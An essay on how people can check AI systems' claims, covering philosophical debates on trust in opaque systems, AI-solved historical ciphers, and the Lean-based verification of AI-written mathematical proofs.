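# Who can verify what an AI system claims about the world

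## What it takes to check an AI system's claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, propose scientific findings, forecast events and answer medical questions. Most people who read these outputs have no way to test the claims in them. For example, a chatbot might tell someone who describes an irregular heartbeat that the cause is premature ventricular contraction, a kind of early extra beat. To test that answer, the person would need an electrocardiogram, the training to read it and enough knowledge of cardiology to rule out other causes. Otherwise, the person can believe the answer, ignore it or ask someone else.

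People were in much the same position before chatbots existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed that diagnosis, along with the link between smoking and lung cancer, among the things he believed without having the evidence for them. Epistemic dependence is believing something on the word of others whose reasons one cannot check, and Hardwig argued that most of what anyone knows rests on it.

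### Knowledge on the word of others

A layperson who has no evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, for instance that the expert has trained in the field and carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argued that this makes the layperson's belief in the claim rational, even if the layperson could never do the inquiry or follow the evidence. But the layperson's reasons are about the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim, so a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

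A layperson can check up on an expert, but mostly by asking another expert, whom they then have to rely on too. Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer if they suspect the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the expert's arguments directly.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community as a whole knows it.

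Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 and put more weight on character. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, quotes the later paper's conclusion that scientists cannot do without trust, and that they have to trust each other's honesty as well as skill. A colleague's report gives a scientist good reason to believe something only if the colleague is competent, careful and honest. Kappel himself proposes that trust can yield knowledge when it is discriminating and gives way when there are signs that something has gone wrong. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) raises a political objection. It argues that Hardwig's account applies less well to democratic life than many philosophers assume, and contrasts trust among scientists with knowledge that an unaccountable institution imposes.

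### Three questions that can have different answers

When the claim comes from an AI system, a reader who wants to know whether to believe it faces three questions:

- Is this claim true?
- Is the system reliable on claims of this kind, that is, how often does it give true results on a stated class of questions?
- Is the checker, meaning the person, group or program that tested the claim, to be trusted?

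In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve a cipher that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart published in 1653, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026). Geby Jaff works at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The cipher consists of two lines of 32 numbers, and it follows a list of 32 petitions in Urquhart's book. Under the model's rule, each number gives the position of a word in the matching petition, and the first letters of those words spell out the message. The result is a rhyming prayer for Charles II, and Urquhart was a committed Royalist. It is very hard to see how such a simple rule could produce this text by accident.

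An objection quickly followed. According to an online analysis reported in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka yüzyılların sırrını 44 dakikada çözdü!*, the British Library's copy of the 1653 book has no cipher at that place. Jaff had cited an 1834 reprint. A reader signing as kjfriedo replied in the comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2026), that the British Library copy does lack the cipher but a copy in the National Library of Scotland has it. The codebreaker David Oranchak worked through the solution in November and found that it appears correct, although he had still not managed to trace the cipher back beyond 1834.

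The claim is very probably true. The first critic seems to have described one book accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and the correction came from someone readers know only by a screen name. Jaff had spent months trying to get various models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success, and had steered this one away from the hardest problems. We can therefore infer little from this one success about how often the system succeeds.

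### How an AI system's word differs from an expert's

A doctor who misreads a scan can lose patients, a lawsuit or a licence, but an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Any liability falls on the people who use it or on the developer that builds and controls it. That removes much of what Hardwig's later paper relied on, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that scientists can trust such systems, as opposed to merely relying on them. The word "testimony" also fits badly because, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, most definitions of it require an intention to communicate, which present systems presumably lack, however much their output reads like a person's.

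A second difference is that people cannot fully trace how the system reached its output. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the signs by which people notice that an expert is failing, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This seems too strong for the systems of 2026. When Claude Fable 5.1 worked on a second, longer Urquhart cipher, its report listed nine letters it could not turn into English and the explanations it had tried. Such notes are useful only if the system tends to flag the places where it is wrong, and nobody can learn that from the notes alone.

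Lange advises users to defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but to hold back when the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider. This advice is sensible, but a layperson can apply most of it only with help from people who have tested the system, and so still relies on Hardwig's chain.

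Checking also has to be fast enough to keep up with the claims. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reported a dramatic rise in submissions to Jim Sanborn, the artist behind an encrypted sculpture whose last section was then unsolved. People who had used chatbots were sending him wrong answers with complete conviction. Sanborn wrote the puzzle, so he could presumably dismiss each one quickly, but he was only one person. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) warn that critical human review could become obsolete as AI systems take over more of knowledge production.

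### What settles a claim, and what the check costs

How serious this is depends on the kind of claim, because some are far cheaper to check than others.

| Kind of claim | What settles it | Cost of checking, compared with producing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A text that nearly carries its own check, such as a deciphered letter | Applying the key to the whole message and seeing whether it makes sense | Very low for a computer; hours to weeks for people who also examine the sources |
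| A formal proof, written in a language so exact that a program can check every step | Running the program | Usually far lower, but somebody must confirm that the formal statement means what the ordinary one does |
| An argument in ordinary mathematical or scientific prose | Experts reading it closely | Often higher, now that a system can write in hours what takes specialists weeks to read |
| A prediction | Measurement, or waiting for the event | Often much higher, and no amount of effort brings next year's outcome forward |
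| A judgement, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects | No test; experts can only compare and pool their opinions | A poll is cheap, but agreement does not settle the question |

For most of the history of science, writing a proof took longer than refereeing it. AI has made the claims in every row of the table easier to produce, but has done much less to make experiments easier. A system could predict the lifetime of a charmed particle in minutes, but to measure it, Hardwig's physicists needed new equipment, an improved accelerator and a place in a series of experiments costing perhaps $10 million.

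Arguments in prose depend most on a verifying community, the experts whose methods and criticism determine whether a claim is accepted. People often disagree about which experts belong in that community.

One answer can also contain several kinds of claim. The chatbot's diagnosis of the irregular heartbeat implies a prediction about what an electrocardiogram will show, which a clinic can test in minutes. If the chatbot adds that the condition is not worth treating, that is partly a judgement about risk and discomfort, which the electrocardiogram cannot settle.

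### A cheap check: the ciphers of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of old ciphers. The best-known is in an 1809 letter from Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy of Italy, to Marshal Marmont, who was stationed on the Adriatic coast. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one low-resolution scan. The letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Its cipher is homophonic, meaning that common letters of the alphabet have several interchangeable signs, so counting how often each sign appears reveals little.

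The system searched the web and found a partial key, catalogued by the historian Daniel Tant, that gave the meaning of 33 signs. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, it worked out the rest by simulated annealing. In this method, a program guesses a key, scores how closely the result resembles French, changes a few values and scores it again, sometimes accepting a worse score to avoid getting stuck. The task took six hours.

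Church published the key together with a script that regenerates the reading, so anyone can repeat the decipherment. He argued that a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing coherent and historically consistent text. A rough calculation supports him. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, there are 26^155 possible keys, and picking out one of them takes about 729 bits of information. A letter in ordinary French or English carries only about 1.5 bits, against 4.7 for a letter drawn at random, so each letter of sensible text supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence about the key. Dividing 729 by 3.2 gives about 230. Beyond that length, which cryptologists call the unicity distance, one should expect only one key to yield sense. The letter is more than five times as long. (The estimate is crude, since signs in ciphers of the period could also stand for syllables or words.)

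Historians could separately check the decipherment against Napoleon's surviving order to Eugène, which sets out what the coded message should contain. Michael Rowe of King's College London told Live Science that the decipherment essentially reproduces the order. This agreement would be weaker evidence if the system had found the order during its web searches and used it to fit the key, but the key would still have to turn every line into French.

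Checking the letter was quick compared with solving it by hand, which could have taken weeks, but less so compared with the system's six hours. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports that Church spent some evenings going over the result before he turned to Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and who confirmed it. Church called verification far more difficult than generating solutions. The gap between solving and checking was wider for a wartime German Enigma message that researchers had been unable to read since 2005. Inc. Russia reported that GPT-6 Astra needed two days to read it, and that Frode Weierud, a retired engineer who runs an archive of such messages, checked the solution and spent several weeks studying the archival material that the model had cited.

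The check also leaves several questions open. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* notes that five signs in the 1809 letter remain ambiguous, because each occurs only once and can be inferred only from the surrounding word. The letter's contents can also be false even if the reading is correct. The historian Zack White observed that Napoleon had 60,000 fewer troops available than the letter states. Checking whether anybody had read the letter before requires archival research. TVovermind's *After Remaining Undeciphered For Over 200 Years, A Letter From Napoleon* mentions sceptics who say that somebody had, though nothing seems to confirm it.

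A wrong reading that still makes sense is a harder problem. Very short messages can fall below the unicity distance, where several keys give acceptable text and there is no way to choose between them from the ciphertext alone. A short gap in a long message can cause similar trouble. In the second Urquhart cipher, Claude Fable 5.1 could not interpret nine letters that decrypt to CONERTHTO. The commenter kjfriedo got the same nine from scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow, so a faulty modern transcription is probably not the cause. Another commenter then proposed reading them as "Conerth to", with Conerth as a variant spelling of the name of a family prominent at the time. That may be right, but the letters may equally be a slip by Urquhart or his printer that happens to resemble a surname, and running the key again would give the same letters in either case.

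Jaff had foreseen this difficulty and told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. Tomokiyo says that AI has solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, and that the hard ones that remain have less relevant data to work from. An AI system's claims about the solved ciphers are therefore unusually easy for people to check, even compared with its claims about other ciphers.

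## Whether experts can vouch for a system nobody understands

Anyone could check the key that GPT-6 Astra found to Eugène's letter by using it to turn the signs into French, so nobody needed to know how the system had found it. Many AI outputs can't be checked this way. When an astronomer has an image classifier sort a million galaxies by shape, the only evidence for most of the labels is that the classifier produced them. Scientists have long relied on instruments in this way, but usually someone understood the instrument well enough to vouch for it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems have no such expert.

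### Koskinen's argument

The argument starts from a view of science that goes back to Hardwig's papers, and it has five steps:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and collective science can manage this dependence only through trust between agents who can answer for their work.
2. Many AI systems that scientists now use are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow in full how the systems reach their outputs.
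3. These systems cannot answer for their work, so scientists can rely on them but cannot trust them.
4. No human can answer for what the systems do either, because nobody understands it fully, including the developer.
5. Scientists therefore depend on something for which no one can answer, and current theories of scientific trust do not cover AI-based science.

The first and third steps use the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope, and if it snaps, the rope has not wronged anyone. A scientist who uses a colleague's measurements trusts her not to have invented them and to have made acceptable choices about risk, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer tumours. Koskinen holds that science needs trust in this moral sense, although training, peer review and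 good records limit how much it needs. *Foundation models for research* (2025) makes the same distinction and reserves trust for people and their organisations so that it stays clear who is responsible.

The second step comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations. He calls a process opaque to someone who does not know everything that bears on its result, though often that person could learn more. He calls it essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for them to know all of it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) separates two ways this can happen. The computer may generate and discard steps too fast for anyone to see, or people may have every step in front of them but lack the time to check them all.

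Most biologists could not explain how an electron microscope works, but they can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that nobody understands an essentially opaque system well enough to be trusted in this way. One of her examples is a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in view, the classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, and the reason is not entirely clear. Scientists would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but they might well miss a subtler error, and nobody could tell them where to look for it.

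A scientist and an AI system might together count as one agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers allow this for other tools, but usually only if the person can notice when something goes wrong. Andy Clark drops this condition because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too, and that historians do not accept recollections as evidence without question.

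The argument applies only where the system's output is itself the justification for a claim. Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm when a system suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means. The argument therefore does not cover the deciphered letters or proofs that a program can check.

### Answering for a system without understanding it

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) rejects the fourth step. He also points out that many machine-learning models in science are transparent, and that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data is well structured. This helps little with systems that write proofs or answer medical questions, because they have no simple substitute.

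Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either understanding everything inside it that leads to its outputs, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He thinks Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which he considers far too demanding. Parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does, though they often have no idea why the child did it. Scientists do not have full insight into their own thinking either, so on the first meaning nobody could take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters argues that methodological training, reporting guidelines, replication and outside scrutiny help science cope with this lack of insight, and that developers and independent auditors could do something similar for AI systems.

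Koskinen answered in May 2024, and Peters quotes her answer at length in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). Koskinen says that somebody must be able to explain, on request, why a system made each classification. Otherwise, she says, nobody can guarantee that the value judgements in the classifications are acceptable. She agrees that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools, but says that they cannot take informed responsibility for the results as knowledge.

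Peters responds with the case of a neuroradiologist who suspects Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region and say that she has trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier readings were highly accurate. Colleagues would normally accept this, although they cannot know what led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that software can give comparable reasons for an opaque model. For example, a method called SHAP estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to an output. Developers can then mask the features it highlights and see whether the model's performance drops. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that these explanations still need much improvement. He also suggests treating trust as a matter of degree, so that scientists might trust AI-based research somewhat less than research by people alone.

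Peters is right that full transparency is too strict a standard, since no scientist meets it. The example of the child is less convincing. Parents who pay for a broken window take responsibility for the damage, but that gives nobody a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. Developers who choose the training data and retrain a model can control how it behaves on average, but they have much less control over whether a particular label is correct. Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons also concern her training and record, not the scan in front of her. If a good record counts for that much, the explanation may be unnecessary.

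### Tested reliability in place of trust

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if nobody understands it. They need compelling evidence that it is reliable in the context in question, from researchers they can trust to have tested it properly. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outsiders tested against structures measured in the laboratory. Biologists use its predictions although nobody knows everything the network learned in training.

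Koskinen commented on drafts of Ortmann's paper but does not appear to have published a reply. Her 2023 paper does object to an earlier version of the idea, on the grounds that tests leave the process as opaque as before and that nobody answers for the choices built into it. This objection seems weak for protein structures, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and a wrong prediction is wrong whatever choices produced it. The objection is stronger for a system that sorts social media posts into "hateful" and "acceptable", because there is nothing to measure and a critic would mostly want to examine the choices.

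Ortmann also keeps more of Koskinen's view than his conclusion suggests. Scientists still have to trust somebody in the moral sense, but that person is now whoever ran the tests. The tester does not need to understand the system, but does need to be honest, competent in the subject and free to publish a bad result.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, raise a different objection: reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding, which must exist in a person whom others can question. They would let doctors use a treatment that trials have shown to work, and have the scientific record list it as verified but not yet understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still use lithium without one. The need for understanding is a good reason to keep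 studying such treatments, but it does not count against Ortmann's claim about when to believe a result.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the fullest account of how tests could justify belief in an opaque system's output. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made today's by luck, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

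Durán and Formanek applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations. On their account, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to have reasons to think their ways of establishing reliability are themselves reliable. For example, a simulation that starts from random numbers cannot be trusted if the program generating them is faulty, so somebody has to check that program, and then check that the test used on it is sound. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

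Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". Durán divides these into three types:

- Technical performance, such as accuracy on test data, low error rates and tolerance of unfamiliar data.
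- Scientific practice, meaning how far the system incorporates accepted theories and concepts and the knowledge of experts in the field.
- The social construction of reliability, in which scientists and others accept or reject the algorithm and its outputs through debate, experiment and replication.

A system that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces shows why the first type is not enough. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the system scored 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, which the system did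 not take into account. Durán concludes that nobody could justifiably believe that a given person was a criminal because the system classified them as one.

Expert debate, which belongs to the third type, has a larger role in the 2025 version of the theory than experts had in 2018. Durán and Formanek then listed expert knowledge last of four sources of reliability and called it rather weak, because it can be idiosyncratic. In the 2025 version, good performance and sound science are both necessary, but they are not enough until the wider community has assessed the output. This is a problem for the theory if reliability means giving true outputs most of the time. Debate among scientists can produce evidence about how reliable an algorithm is, or persuade the developer to change it, but it cannot itself make the algorithm reliable in that sense.

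### One output: baricitinib

Durán's main example is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In 2020, a team led by Peter Richardson used a system from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and the system proposed baricitinib.

The system does reasonably well on the first two types of indicator. It searches a large network of links between diseases, genes and drugs, using a method with a long record of success on such networks. The network also encodes accepted biology. It shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells, as well as JAK1 and JAK2, which relay signals in the immune system. Some rival drugs inhibited only AAK1.

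Ennio Favalli and colleagues then warned that blocking those immune signals could weaken the body's defence against viruses, leaving some patients open to infections such as herpes. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and research on the drug continued. In large randomised trials, baricitinib later reduced deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19.

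The community handled this claim well, but the case does not fit the definition closely. Durán gives no figure for how often the system's earlier suggestions were right, so we do not know whether most of its outputs were true. The search method's record shows that it is good at finding paths through a network, but not that it is good at finding drugs that work. The most important evidence was about baricitinib itself, and came from immunologists who knew what the drug does and from trials in patients. Nobody would have kept prescribing it because of the system's reliability if the trials had failed, and doctors would have had the same reason to use a drug chosen at random if it had succeeded in those trials.

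### When a new claim differs from the tested ones

Even a well-measured success rate describes only past cases of a particular kind. Durán and Formanek say that a process which is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, but a lot depends on what counts as similar. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

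Having a doctor use the system does not remove the problem. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) study how researchers measure whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The measurement requires cases with known answers, but a doctor needs a prediction for a new patient because the answer is not yet known. A good average can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients.

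Every claim belongs to many classes, and the system may have a different success rate in each, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. A chatbot's diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat is a medical answer, a cardiology answer, an answer to a layperson's description and perhaps an answer that contradicts what most doctors would say. The last class matters most here because people have the most to gain from an AI system when it produces a claim that experts do not already believe.

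Suppose researchers ask a system whether the standard answer is right in each of 10,000 cases. The standard answer is right in 9,900 and wrong in 100. The system judges 95% of each group correctly.

| | Standard answer is right | Standard answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System agrees with the standard answer | 9,405 | 5 | 9,410 |
| System contradicts it | 495 | 95 | 590 |

The system is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, or 95%. When it agrees with the standard answer, it is almost never wrong. But only 95 of its 590 surprising claims, or 16%, are true, because its errors on 5% of ordinary cases far outnumber the real surprises.

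More generally, if the system is right with probability *a* in both groups and the standard answer is wrong in a share *p* of cases, then the share of surprising claims that are true is

*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

This is above one half only when *p* is greater than 1 − *a*, so the system's surprising claims are mostly false whenever real surprises are rarer than its errors. In a young field where the standard answer is wrong a fifth of the time, the same system would be right in 83% of its surprising claims. In the original example, even a system with 99% accuracy would be right in only half of its surprising claims.

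These figures probably overstate the system's reliability, since they assume it does as well on unusual cases as on routine ones. If it caught only half of the real surprises, 9% of its surprising claims would be true, and its overall score would barely change. A system that always repeated the standard answer would score 99% on the same questions and never discover anything. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a surprising claim is true.

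### Who has to do the checking

A track record can justify relying on a system for routine answers. For surprising answers, someone has to check the claims directly, at least until the system has a track record on those too. Building that record need not take long. If experts checked a random 60 of the 590 claims, they could estimate the share that are true to within about nine percentage points. But the record would no longer apply once the developer changed the system or users began asking about a new subject.

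The checker's mistakes must also be independent of the system's. If all 590 claims went through a second test that was right 95% of the time and erred on different cases, about 115 would pass, and nearly four in five of those would be true. If the second test were the same system run again, and it repeated its errors, all 590 would pass and 16% would be true, as before. Heidari and Mohseni reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems are worse than people. Even a system more accurate than any scientist might not stay accurate in a new domain, and confirming that it does requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system. For now, they say, this check needs people who understand the subject.

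Skill with AI systems is no substitute for understanding the subject they are applied to. Durán describes a model that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those who also had asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the hospital records, but the asthmatics in them had received different care from other patients. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma. A programmer looking at the accuracy figures would have seen nothing wrong, but a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see why the prediction was misleading.

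Checking only the surprising claims would greatly reduce the work, since they make up 590 of the 10,000 replies in the example. But a layperson who asks a chatbot about an irregular heartbeat often does not know the standard answer, and so cannot tell whether the reply departs from it.

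## Checking AI-written proofs by computer

Somebody has to check surprising claims directly, and in mathematics a computer can now do most of the checking. Many of the AI-written proofs of 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura developed Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that software is correct. Mathematicians later began using it and built Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems.

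Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs, because it took so long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one textbook page takes about a working week. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the proof as a dense, 166-page manuscript. At the 2005 rate, one person would have needed more than three years to formalise it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it in 17 hours. Mathematicians call formalisation by an AI system autoformalisation.

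### From a statement to an accepted proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, the theorem and its proof might look like this:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

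The first two lines are the statement. They introduce a real number x, the assumption that x is at least −1, and the conclusion that the cubic is at least zero. The other three lines are instructions, called tactics in Lean. The first tactic proves that the cubic equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the second substitutes that expression into the conclusion. The third finishes the proof. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so their product is not negative either.

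Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, a single expression that contains every step. Each statement is a type in Lean, and a proof of it is an object of that type, roughly as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". For example, the Mathlib theorem `mul_nonneg` takes two proofs, one for each of two numbers, that the number is not negative, and returns a proof that their product is not negative. A long proof term nests many theorems like this inside one another.

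A small core program, the kernel, then works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The kernel does not rely on the tactics, so a faulty tactic can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. De Moura tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

Finally, the command `#print axioms` lists everything the proof assumes without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three axioms that Mathlib relies on. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule for picking it. The third is used when mathematicians merge equivalent objects into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

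### What people still have to judge

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. This holds for proofs of any length, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement faithfully translates the original claim. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to formalise the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers, but instead formalises the claim that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a proof of the claim about primes, because it is also true.

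Meta ran into this problem on a large scale. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the results. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalised 56% of one book's target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find any accurate ones. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder and found that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

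The axioms also need checking. An author can add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the theorem, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. An author can also leave a lemma unproved with the placeholder `sorry`, or use the tactic `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. A reader can find all of these by looking at the axiom list. A proof may also depend on material that is not in the files. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a second paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), they stated in their code repository that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

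The kernel could also have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, like all software, has had bugs. It adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The reference kernel is written in C++, and another, nanoda, is written in Rust. Lean hosts a site where anyone can submit a kernel, since disagreements between kernels expose bugs that running one kernel alone would miss (Lean, 2026).

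The source files can also interfere with the check. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files. Checkers can avoid this by exporting the finished proof terms as plain data, which a separate program can read without running any of the author's code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

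On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof, which was written entirely in Lean. The proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

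The statement is a few lines long and was in Mathlib before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that included it about 20 months before Alpöge's announcement. It states that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the definition leaves that point out.

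A reader also has to know that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. The definition is technical, but Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a number theorist can confirm that the definition is correct without following its details.

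According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verifiers used two separate comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved this statement and not an easier one. An older tool, SafeVerify, shows how such a comparison works. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes two compiled files and checks whether the second proves the theorems set out in the first. People therefore have to read only the first file, which can be short.

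Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives a detailed account of it.

| Check | What it could catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | Gaps and invalid steps | No errors |
| Comparing the main theorems with reference statements | A weaker or altered theorem | All five matched |
| Listing the axioms | Assumptions in place of proofs | Only the three standard axioms |
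| Running nanoda on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Running con-leche, another separate checker | A bug in the other checkers | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Running lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | A bug in the C++ kernel | All modules passed, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful check on the definition, because a mistake in it would probably make some of those derivations fail.

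Separately written kernels follow the same rules, so they would share any mistake in those rules. Mint (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs depend on a formal definition of correctness and on whatever program checked them. Still, an error would have to go undetected by several programs that work differently. The checks also used an inert export, which isolated them from any malicious code in the source files.

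The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November, the day after the announcement. In the passages that Mint quotes, they express "full confidence" in the proof and certify that both the statement and the proof are correct. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, as did the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean and whose donors include the AI company Harmonic. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the signatories had checked four things:

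- that the formal statement expresses the problem correctly
- that the code compiles
- that the theorem Alpöge proved is the expected one
- that the proof is valid.

According to unwire.hk, dozens of people had rebuilt the code by then without finding an error. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors either (Techno-Science, 2026). On the afternoon of 22 November, Sutherland's log listed some full replays as still running, but several separate checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

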